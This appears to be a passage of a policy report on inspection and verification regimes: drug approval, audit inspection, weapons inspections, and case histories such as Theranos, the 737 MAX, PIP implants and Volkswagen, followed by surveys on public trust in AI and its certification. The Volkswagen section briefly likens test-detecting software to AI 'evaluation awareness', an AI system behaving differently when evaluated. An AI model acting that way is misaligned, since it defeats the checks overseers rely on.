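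The law also applied to drugs already on sale, which provides a test of how well reputation had worked. Expert panels reviewed about 3,400 products that had reached the market between 1938 and 1962. The FDA eventually judged roughly three in ten of them ineffective. Doctors had prescribed some of these drugs for decades, because patients often recover anyway and a doctor who sees one patient at a time can't tell what would have happened without the drug.

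A controlled trial compares patients who receive a new medicine with similar patients who don't. The company developing the medicine runs the trial and pays for it, so it controls much of the evidence. To make manipulation harder, the FDA examines the trial plan, can reanalyse the data on individual patients and inspects some of the hospitals where the trial takes place.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 US drug law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and had harmed patients more than it helped them. Other researchers found that new drugs were reaching British patients years before American ones. Peltzman's critics replied that the number of new drugs had started to fall before the law passed, and that it fell in other countries too. Nobody has settled how much of the decline the law caused. The delay did harm patients, but officials had little reason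 to notice. The victims of a bad drug appear on television, while patients who die waiting for a good one seldom know that it exists.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. Over the next decade the typical review time roughly halved. A company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, as Bolton and colleagues recommend for credit ratings. But the agency still depends on the industry for much of its budget, and the two renegotiate the terms every five years.

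Trials also miss some harms. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only a 26 percent chance of including one such death. A harm that resembles a common illness is even harder to recognise. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004, after a longer trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Many older patients have these without taking the drug. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to require further studies after approval and made companies publish the results of many trials, including unfavourable ones.

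### Inspecting the auditors

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts in partnerships that didn't appear on its balance sheet. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron in 2000 for the audit and $27 million for other services, so it risked losing large fees if it displeased its client. At the time, reviews of accounting firms' work came mostly from other accounting firms.

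In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of listed companies, and barred those auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. The board inspects the biggest firms every year and the others at least every three years. Its inspectors choose which audits to examine and then read the files. The board can fine a firm or ban it from auditing listed companies. It is funded mainly by a levy on listed companies, so an audit firm can't cut the board's income by complaining about an inspection.

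In 2024 the inspectors found serious deficiencies in 39 percent of the audits they reviewed, down from 46 percent in 2023. For the four largest American firms the rate fell from 26 to 20 percent. A serious deficiency means that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, though the accounts may still have been correct. The rates don't represent audits in general, because the inspectors concentrate on the ones they consider risky. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a falling rate reflects better auditing or more lenient inspection.

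Firms have also tried to defeat the inspections. KPMG, one of the four, hired people from the PCAOB, obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to examine, and then reworked some of the files. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

For years China refused to let the board inspect auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong, although their clients were raising money from American investors. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would eventually remove those clients from American stock exchanges if the refusal continued. China gave the board access in 2022. The inspectors first examined eight audits by two firms and found serious deficiencies in seven.

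The board's independent levy doesn't protect it from politicians. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, though the Senate dropped the provision.

### Conditions for useful inspection

The four systems differ in what inspectors can measure, whether they can get access to anything undeclared, who pays them, and what happens after a failure.

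| System | What inspectors measure | Access beyond what the inspected party declares | Source of money | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Broad only under an Additional Protocol | Member states | Report to the UN Security Council |
| Biological weapons | No agreed quantity | None | No inspectorate to fund | Complaint to the UN Security Council |
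| Medicines | Patients' results with and without the drug | Visits to trial sites | Taxes and company fees | No permission to sell |
| US company accounts | Audit files, against a standard | Any listed-company audit the inspectors choose | Levy on listed companies | Fines, bans and removal from stock exchanges |

A measurable object matters because it gives both sides something definite to argue about. Iraq could invent a story about its bacterial nutrients, but it still had to account for the missing tonnes. For the same reason, proposals to inspect AI development across borders often start with counting computer chips. Measurement can also narrow inspectors' attention, as it did at Tuwaitha, where they counted fuel while a weapons programme was hidden at the same site.

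Inspectors' access to undeclared sites and independent funding are both easier to write into law than to maintain. Iran withdrew the access it had granted, and the largest contributors to the International Atomic Energy Agency can leave it short of money by paying late.

The effects of an inconclusive inspection differ most in who suffers them. If the FDA receives too little evidence, the company can't sell its drug, so it has a strong reason to supply more. China changed its position when continued refusal would have forced its companies off American exchanges. When the IAEA reports that it cannot verify Iran's uranium, Iran keeps the uranium, and other governments have to agree on a response. A deployer is in the drug company's position if it needs permission first, and closer to Iran's if it can release a product and answer questions later.

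Four systems are too few to prove that these conditions are sufficient, or even that each is necessary. The FDA also had the support of a rich country's courts, and auditors inspect organizations that have less to hide than armies do. Good inspectorates may also result partly from cooperation, since countries and firms that intend to comply are more willing to create them.

No one can know how many violations the inspectors missed. Before 1991, Iraq would have counted as a success for nuclear safeguards. Historians know about its programme because it lost a war, and about the Soviet biological weapons programme because people defected. Enron's accounting fraud was exposed when the company ran out of money. Large, leaky or unlucky schemes are therefore likely to be overrepresented among the known failures, while a small programme with loyal staff may never be discovered. A system that has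 caught five violators may have caught all of them or only a tenth. Successes are undercounted too, because a government that decides against building a secret reactor for fear of inspectors doesn't announce it.

In Gujarat, backchecks, which repeated the auditors' measurements, showed how much the auditors had missed. The review of old medicines was a similar check made decades late. The PCAOB rechecks a selection of company audits, but nobody can recheck a weapons site that inspectors never suspected existed.

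## Case histories where trust or credentials stood in for checking

Weapons inspectors and drug reviewers have a duty to look for evidence of their own, but people have often accepted a technology on weaker grounds, because they admired its maker or saw an official mark on it. Court records and official inquiries document how this went wrong for a blood test, an airliner and a breast implant, and how a diesel car passed an official test it should have failed. In two well-known cases, in genetics and nuclear power, insiders policed themselves, and most observers think they did it well.

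### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes left Stanford University at 19 to found Theranos, which promised to run hundreds of medical tests on a drop or two of blood from a fingertip. Investors put in more than $700 million, according to the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018), and valued the company at $9 billion at its peak, according to Axios' *SEC charges Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes with "massive fraud"* (2018).

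The board of Theranos, Elizabeth Holmes's blood-testing company, included the former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger. Most of its members knew far more about war and diplomacy than about blood chemistry. Investors relied on the board and on one another, and the board relied on Holmes. Hardly anyone outside the company had seen data comparing its device's results with those of an ordinary laboratory. In February 2015, John Ioannidis, a Stanford medical researcher, pointed out in the medical journal *JAMA* that Theranos had received wide press coverage but was absent from the scientific literature. Holmes also used other companies' credentials. She testified at her trial that she had put the logos of two drug companies on reports written by Theranos before sending them to Walgreens, the pharmacy chain that offered its tests.

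Checking Theranos's claims would not have been hard. Bill Maris, who ran Google's venture capital fund, told Business Insider in 2015 that the fund had sent a colleague to a Walgreens to take the company's blood test. The staff wanted blood from a vein instead of a finger prick, and the fund didn't invest.

Two young Theranos employees, Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, saw the device fail quality checks. Shultz told his grandfather George, who believed Holmes instead. Both employees then helped John Carreyrou of the Wall Street Journal, whose articles began in October 2015. Cheung also wrote to the federal agency that oversees laboratories, and its inspectors found failings that put patients in immediate danger. BioCentury's *SEC charges Theranos with fraud* summarises the SEC's later complaint, which alleged that the device could do "only a small number of tests" and that Theranos ran most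 of the rest on other companies' machines. Kingshuk Das, who took over the laboratory after the inspection, testified that the device was "unsuitable for clinical use", as Courthouse News reports.

Holmes and her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, are serving terms of 135 and 155 months, according to CBS News' *Appeals court upholds convictions of Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes*. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen (2025), in *USA v. Holmes*, upheld the convictions and an order to repay $452 million. Her amended opinion that December left both in place.

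A jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes of defrauding Theranos's investors but not its patients. Yet the investors were better able to protect themselves, because they had chosen to take a risk and could have insisted on seeing data first. Patients went to a familiar pharmacy and had no reason to suspect the tests were risky.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and delegation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American airliners, but it doesn't check every part of a design itself. It delegates much of the work to "authorized representatives", employees of the manufacturer who act on the FAA's behalf. Dan Elwell, then the agency's acting head, told the Senate in 2019 that doing without delegation would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. Flying became much safer over the decades in which the FAA relied on delegation.

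The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It acted on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. When that sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

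The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes what Boeing's representatives knew but did not pass on. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds, but in a simulator in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Four representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One representative agreed to the plan. In 2015 another asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, but Boeing kept the design.

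The following March, managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA to let it take MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who replied said they felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. Their position was much like that of Gujarat's auditors, except that the company they checked paid them a salary instead of a fee. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But its most damaging passages come from Boeing's own emails and minutes. The committee also accepts that some of these silences broke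 no rule, so stricter enforcement of the existing rules would not have been enough.

Congress responded in 2020 by requiring manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and by penalising managers who interfere with employees acting for the FAA. The agency had already taken back one delegated task in 2019, issuing the airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX. Even so, in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled the four bolts that held it. The FAA had been signing the certificates itself for more than four years by then, but changing the signer made little difference if neither signer looked behind the panel.

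The FAA has since returned the task to Boeing in stages. In September 2025 Boeing and the agency began issuing certificates in alternate weeks, which the FAA said would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. Lee (2026) reported for Bloomberg that in February 2026 the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, still wanted more work from Boeing before returning full responsibility. In July the FAA (2026) announced that it would return full responsibility for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, because it had found comparable production quality in the weeks when Boeing issued certificates and the weeks when the FAA did.

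Comparing alternate weeks is a sensible test, and better evidence than a promise. But everyone at the factory could know whose week it was, and the announcement gives no figures. The comparison also doesn't test what went wrong with MCAS. As Airways notes, the restored power covers individual aircraft, not the approval of designs. Good workmanship in both sets of weeks doesn't show that a Boeing employee would now tell the FAA about an awkward simulator result. For designs, the best recent evidence is the MAX 10, the largest version of the aircraft. The FAA approved it in October 2026 after long reviews and thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

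### PIP breast implants

In the European Union, a government-accredited private company called a notified body assesses the makers of riskier medical devices before they can use the CE mark. The maker chooses and pays the notified body. The French implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier.

From late 2002 PIP filled many of its implants with a cheap, unapproved silicone gel that it mixed itself. TÜV's auditors visited 13 times between 1997 and January 2010 without reporting a breach of the rules, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. PIP hid the gel before the yearly audits, as the Aix-en-Provence appeal court explained in *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon du 20 janvier* (2021).

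PIP couldn't hide its purchases so easily. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), noted that the accounts open to the auditors showed PIP had bought too little approved silicone gel for the number of implants it made, and none in 2004. UN inspectors caught Iraq through the same kind of comparison, though Iraq had bought too much. In a companion ruling, the Cour de cassation cited a finding that the auditors should have noticed the mismatch at their visit in November 2004, more than five years before the fraud came to light. The court also found that they had played down the faults they did record and had grown steadily closer to the company. This fits Moore and colleagues' account of bias that auditors don't notice in themselves.

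The EU's top court held in 2017 that a notified body such as TÜV had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, though it had to act on signs of trouble (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, 2017). TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) adds that the company's job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test the finished implants, and that criminal courts have recognised it as a victim of the fraud. This is a fair defence of TÜV, but it does little to defend the CE mark, because a woman choosing an implant would hardly have guessed that it could carry the mark without anyone having tested what was inside.

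Surgeons discovered the fault through their patients. *Comparison of the Explantation Rate of Poly Implant Prothèse, Allergan, and Pérouse* reports that PIP's implants were rupturing unusually often, which led to more frequent inspections. In March 2010 the French medicines agency found the unapproved gel. By then PIP had sold nearly a million implants. More than 18,000 French women later had theirs removed.

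PIP went into liquidation that year, and its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, was sentenced to four years in prison. The women sought compensation from the certifier, TÜV, whose lawyer called it a scapegoat chosen because it was solvent, as Euronews (2021) reported. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, while German courts had rejected every such claim, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. The Aix court let 13,456 women proceed in 2021 and awarded them €3,000 each as a first payment for anxiety. The Cour de cassation sent parts of the litigation back to a lower court in 2023. It ruled in 2024 that a certifier can be liable for not making unannounced inspections it should have made, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

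The scandal heavily influenced the EU's new rules on medical devices (Mezher, 2017, *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*). Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. PIP used its own gel for more than seven years, so even that modest schedule would have led to at least one unannounced visit.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's cars, unlike PIP's implants, went through an official test of the product itself. American regulators measured a car's exhaust while it ran on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds. Every maker knew the pattern, which made results comparable but also made the test easy to recognise. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen's software used cues such as the position of the steering wheel to detect a test, and ran the pollution controls fully only during testing.

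In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. It expected the cars to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. The engineers put portable instruments in the boot of each car and drove it around California. Their 2014 report, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, found that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars had passed in the laboratory. A third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the instruments were working and the standard was achievable.

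Another hundred laboratory tests would have produced another hundred passes. The road measurement succeeded because it gave the software nothing to recognise, and because a gram of nitrogen oxide is the same thing on a motorway as in a laboratory. (Evaluators of AI systems have the first half of this problem, which they call evaluation awareness, without the convenience of the second.)

Regulators might have thought of testing cars on the road sooner. In 1998, makers of truck engines settled with the US government over software that let emissions rise on the highway. The settlement led to road testing for trucks, for which West Virginia University developed portable equipment, but no regulator extended the idea to cars.

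Even after the engineers' report, which was done under a contract worth about $70,000, Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and recalled cars for a repair that didn't work. It admitted the deception only in September 2015, when officials refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. The company later pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in U.S. penalties. The EU began testing new models on the road in 2017.

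### Asilomar

By the early 1970s biologists could splice genes from one organism into another. Some worried that a modified bacterium might escape and spread disease. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows they did. In February 1975 about 140 researchers met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume.

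Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed to match precautions for recombinant DNA research to the estimated danger. Work that looked harmless could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, while riskier work needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, made a stricter version of the rules a condition of its grants. It relaxed them over the following years as no evidence of danger appeared. Nobody has traced an epidemic or a serious accident to the work.

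This outcome is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experiments turned out to be less dangerous than people had feared, so careless laboratories might have done no harm either. Compliance was good but not perfect. In 1977 scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing a Harvard team to isolate the gene for insulin, used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material, and the public learned of the incident months later from the journal *Science*.

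Other critics object to who took part. Senator Edward Kennedy said in 1975 that the scientists "were making public policy", and doing so in private. The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the organisers narrowed the discussion to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the commercial uses of genetics. So even if the scientists at Asilomar were right about safety, that didn't settle whether they were entitled to decide. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took up that question in 1976. It halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents to review it. The board heard months of testimony and let the research continue with some extra conditions, so the scientists then had the consent of some local residents, which Asilomar couldn't have given them.

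### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. By the end of the year, American nuclear companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how INPO worked. The title refers to the companies' belief that one more serious accident, at any company's plant, could end the industry.

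INPO sends a team of its own staff and engineers borrowed from other plants to a site for about two weeks. They watch people work as well as reading the files, which avoids much of what Power criticizes about audits. They then grade the plant. In the period Rees studied, INPO announced the grades at a private meeting of the companies' chief executives, so a chief executive with a badly run plant had to sit among colleagues whose businesses he was endangering. The industry's insurer also considered the grades when setting premiums.

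Unplanned reactor shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to around one a year by the early 1990s. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules over the same years, and every shutdown costs a company money. Rees himself gives the government much of the credit for making peer pressure effective. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO complained about poor discipline for years with little result. The commission closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO took its criticisms to the company's board only after the closure, and the top executives then left.

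INPO keeps its reports secret, arguing that engineers speak more openly when their words won't appear in a newspaper. The campaign group Public Citizen sued for copies that the commission held, and lost in 1992. INPO therefore provides verification for the companies, but people living near a plant have to take its word. Neither INPO nor the commission noticed in time that acid was eating into the reactor lid at Davis-Besse in Ohio. When workers discovered the hole in 2002, it had gone through about 15 centimetres of steel, and a liner about a centimetre thick was holding back the reactor's pressure.

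### Comparing the cases

In each of the four failures, somebody inside the company had the decisive evidence well before the public did.

| Product | Evidence inside the company | What brought the fault to light | Time in use by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theranos blood tests | Failed quality checks | Employees, a reporter and laboratory inspectors | About 2 years |
| Boeing 737 MAX | A simulator test and internal warnings | Two crashes | 17 months to the first crash |
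| PIP implants | The company's own gel recipe and purchases | Ruptures, then a government inspection | More than 7 years |
| Volkswagen diesels | The software | Road tests by a university | About 7 years |

In each of these cases, someone other than the body that had vouched for the product discovered the problem. Employees were often the easiest source of evidence, though the case of Boeing's representatives shows that people who know about a problem may keep quiet if their employer controls their careers. When no employee speaks up, outsiders need a measurement the company doesn't control, like the surgeons' count of ruptures or the readings from the instruments in the boot.

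Asilomar and INPO had the advantage of dealing with a few dozen institutions that knew each other well. An accident at one would have hurt them all, so each had a selfish reason to care how the others behaved, whereas a failure at Theranos was good news for rival laboratories. The reviewers at Asilomar and INPO could also judge the work because they did the same work themselves, and they were backed by government bodies that could withhold a grant or close a plant.

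Two successes can't show which of these mattered. The chemical industry offers a partial test. After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. They too feared that one firm's accident would damage them all, and they had plenty of experts. But for its first years the programme had no outside checks or real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), found that its members cut their pollution more slowly than similar companies that hadn't joined. A shared fear of accidents apparently isn't enough, and careless firms may join to look responsible.

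Competition probably matters as well. American nuclear companies in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers. The scientists who broke the NIH's rules were competing to get results first. Berg warned in *Nature* in 2008 that it would be too late for another Asilomar once company scientists dominated a field. Companies that share a danger can also have a reason to hide bad news together, and INPO's secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to rule that out.

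All six cases are famous, so they are a poor guide to how often trust fails. Suppose 1,000 products reach the market on trust and 20 go badly wrong, while another 1,000 pass independent checks first and 5 go badly wrong. In a book with a chapter on each failure, four out of five chapters would be about misplaced trust, although 98 percent of the trusted products were fine. Checking cuts the failure rate by three quarters in this example, but a reader couldn't work that out from the book, because it leaves out the 1,975 products that caused no trouble. The two successes have the opposite bias, since few people write histories of self-policing schemes that achieved nothing.

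## Surveys and survey experiments on whom the public trusts and what it wants checked

Survey answers about AI can look contradictory. Most people are wary of AI, but a great many use it, and in some countries people have little faith in the governments they want to regulate it. Some of these contradictions disappear when wariness of AI, use of it, support for regulation and trust in government are treated as separate questions.

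### Trust in AI, in companies and in governments

A person can think that a chatbot gives good answers, that its maker is reckless and that the regulator is hopeless. Surveys have separate questions for each opinion, but headlines often merge them into "trust in AI".

The largest survey on trust in AI systems themselves, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. It found that 54 percent were wary of trusting AI, although 72 percent accepted its use. The fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. People trusted AI's technical ability more than its safety, security or effect on society.

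Americans are more doubtful than average. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 2 percent fully trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions and 29 percent trusted it somewhat (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Gallup surveyed 3,152 adults for the next wave in June 2026 and found that use of AI and self-reported knowledge of it had risen considerably, but trust had barely changed (*SCSP American Priorities for AI*, 2026).

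For companies and governments, the most useful figures come from the Pew Research Center, which put matching questions to 5,119 American adults in February 2026. One was how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly", and the other was about the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, give the full range of answers:

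| Confidence | In companies to act responsibly | In the government to regulate |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal or quite a bit | 8% | 5% |
| Some | 25% | 20% |
| Not too much or none | 59% | 67% |
| Not sure | 6% | 7% |

The results depend heavily on whether the middle answer counts as confidence. A third of Americans have at least "some" confidence in the companies, but only one in twelve have more than that. The same is true of Gillespie and colleagues' figures. In the richer countries, 64 percent had "moderate to high" confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public's interest, but only 30 percent had high confidence.

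Answers about the government also depend on who is running it. In 2024, under President Biden, Pew found that 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats lacked confidence in its ability to regulate AI. By February 2026, under President Trump, the figures were 61 percent for Republicans and 74 percent for Democrats. Few respondents can have learned anything in between about how well federal officials evaluate AI models, so their answers probably reflected their opinion of the president.

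AI companies are not unusually unpopular. In a June poll on confidence in American institutions (Gallup, 2026), 20 percent of respondents had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies, compared with 28 percent for banks, 17 percent for newspapers and 9 percent for Congress. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27 percent trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30 to 20 percent. That question covered all businesses that use AI, so it doesn't measure trust in the few companies that build the most capable systems.

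### Who should do the testing

Independent experts come first whenever Americans choose among possible checkers. Three surveys offered them alongside the government and the companies.

| Survey | Question | Independent experts | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Who should test AI for safety before release | 72% | 48% | 37% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Which three they most trust to regulate AI | 48% | 33% (a new federal agency) | 21% |
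| Fathom, 2025 | Whom they trust to govern AI | 56% | 35% | 50% |

Only the first row is about testing. People could name more than one tester, so its figures add up to well over 100 percent, and many of those who wanted independent experts also wanted the government or the company involved. The second row comes from Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 17 percent trusted nobody on the list. The third row comes from Fathom (2025), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI and so has a stake in the answer.

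The surveys differ on whether the government or the companies come second. Americans would rather have the government than the companies do the testing, but Fathom found more trust in the companies, and Pew's respondents had slightly more confidence in the companies' conduct than in the government's ability to regulate. These views are compatible, because a person can have a low opinion of a regulator and still see that it has less to gain than the company from a favourable result.

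The independent experts' lead is somewhat suspect because they are the only option without a record. "The government" and "AI companies" remind people of actual politicians and executives, while "independent experts" reminds them of nobody in particular, and both words are favorable. The auditors in Gujarat would have fit the description until repeat measurements showed that their reports were inaccurate. A fairer question would name a specific evaluator and who pays it.

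Gillespie and colleagues asked people in all 47 countries about eight specific safeguards for AI. Assurance by an independent third party ranked lowest, with 74 percent saying it would make them more willing to trust an AI system. The other seven scored between 82 and 86 percent, and the right to keep one's data out of the system ranked highest. KPMG helped pay for the study and sells such assurance, so the low ranking does not favor the sponsor. But the differences are small, and respondents did not have to give up anything to get a safeguard.

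People also want a human to check AI's individual decisions. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults, who were fairly open to AI in medicine as long as a person reviewed what it did. Sixty percent were uncomfortable with its use for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30 percent were comfortable.

Some polls find nearly unanimous support for checking powerful systems before release. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 adults, 89 percent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. The same share wanted companies to publish their safety-test results, and 80 percent would let the federal government block a risky system. At least on the disclosure question, the four published answers, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose",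 account for all respondents, so people without an opinion were probably counted as supporting or opposing. Respondents also give up nothing by supporting a review. Vigers and Lall's survey did mention a tradeoff, and 80 percent still wanted rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly.

### Why people use what they say they distrust

About half of American adults use chatbots, and roughly a quarter use them every day, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Yet 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly. Pew asked again in October, in a survey of 5,273 adults. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Gottfried, Anderson and Park, 2026) reports that more adults now worry about the pace.

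Part of the gap exists because users and doubters are often different people. Half the country doesn't use chatbots, and 45 percent of these non-users give distrust of the answers as a major reason. But many users have doubts too. In Vigers and Lall's survey, only 46 percent of AI users trusted it at least somewhat to be fair and unbiased. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 48 percent of daily users were worried about AI, nearly the same share as in the whole population.

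People may trust a chatbot to suggest a recipe but not to screen job applicants. Trust also depends on how much control they have. A fifth of American adults get medical advice from chatbots, although most are uneasy about AI diagnosing patients. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash at home can ignore the reply, but a patient whose hospital adopts the same technology may not have that choice or even know it is being used.

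Sixty percent of Americans read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results, though these are hard to avoid when searching. Under O'Neill's rule, behaviour reveals trust only where people have alternatives, so the number of users is limited evidence of public trust.

The evidence on how people use AI is more worrying. In a May 2026 poll of 1,501 adults, reported in Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), more than a quarter had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it. Two thirds of the employees in Gillespie and colleagues' study had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it. These people may have been sensible, since checking every answer would defeat the purpose of asking. But their stated wariness evidently does little to protect them when they use AI.

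Navigator Research found that frequent users were almost as likely as Americans overall to want more regulation (62 percent compared with 66 percent).

### Differences between countries

Gillespie and colleagues found higher trust in emerging economies on every measure.

| Share of respondents | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI systems | 39% | 57% |
| Accept the use of AI | 65% | 84% |
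| Have at least moderate confidence in big technology companies | 64% | 84% |
| Have at least moderate confidence in their government's development and use of AI | 58% | 65% |
| Think current laws and safeguards are adequate | 37% | 55% |

The fourth row covers governments' own use of AI, for instance in public services, and a government could do that well and still regulate companies badly. Answers differ more between individual countries than between the two groups. In India 73 percent thought the safeguards adequate and in China 69 percent, compared with 29 percent in the United States and 23 percent in New Zealand. India was also the only country where fewer than half of respondents thought AI needed regulation. The Edelman Trust Barometer, a yearly survey by a public relations firm, found a similar contrast in 2025, when 72 percent of people in China and 32 percent in the United States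 trusted AI.

These figures do not measure how safe AI is in each country. People in emerging economies reported more AI training and more regular use, and they may have more to gain from a cheap tutor or translator. Online surveys also tend to reach the educated and well-off in poorer countries, and in Gillespie and colleagues' data high earners were twice as likely as low earners to trust AI. In China and the Gulf monarchies, some respondents may have thought it wiser not to criticise the government.

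### What a certificate does to trust

Gillespie and colleagues built a statistical model of what predicts trust in AI. The strongest predictor by far was a combination of belief in existing safeguards and confidence in the institutions that use AI, with a coefficient of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits and −0.08 for perceived risks. They conclude that better safeguards would support trust.

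The model can't establish that, because it uses answers that people gave at a single time. Someone who likes AI may assume that the law regulates it adequately. Although 83 percent of respondents weren't aware of any law or policy on AI in their own country, 43 percent thought the existing ones adequate. Even if everyone who knew of a law or policy thought so, about six in ten of the people who held that view would not have known of any.

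An experiment can better test whether a certificate affects trust by showing it to some people and not others. Researchers have run few such experiments on AI, and the results conflict. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues, in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), surveyed 302 people and found that a label increased trust in an AI system and willingness to use it, especially where the stakes were high. In an online experiment, Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues found that seals generally made no difference to trust, except among participants who trusted the institution that issued them (*In Seal We Trust?*, 2024). The experiment did not assign people to trust the issuer, so these participants may have been more trusting in general. Participants found seals based on verification the hardest to understand, but they wanted verification most.

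A seal may only pass on trust that people already have in its issuer, which would explain both the null result and why those who design AI labels argue about who should award them. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), one person wanted a central body so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label". Others thought self-certification could work if users could read the criteria. Some interviewees worried that technical scores would overwhelm or bore ordinary users.

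*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports a larger experiment with a different kind of label. A representative sample of 3,861 people saw a news article about a proposed policy. Those who also saw a label disclosing that AI had produced the article thought it less accurate and were less interested in the policy, but the label didn't change their support for the policy or their general concern about online misinformation. Disclosures differ from certificates, but the result is a reason not to assume that a few words on a product will shift people's wider opinions.

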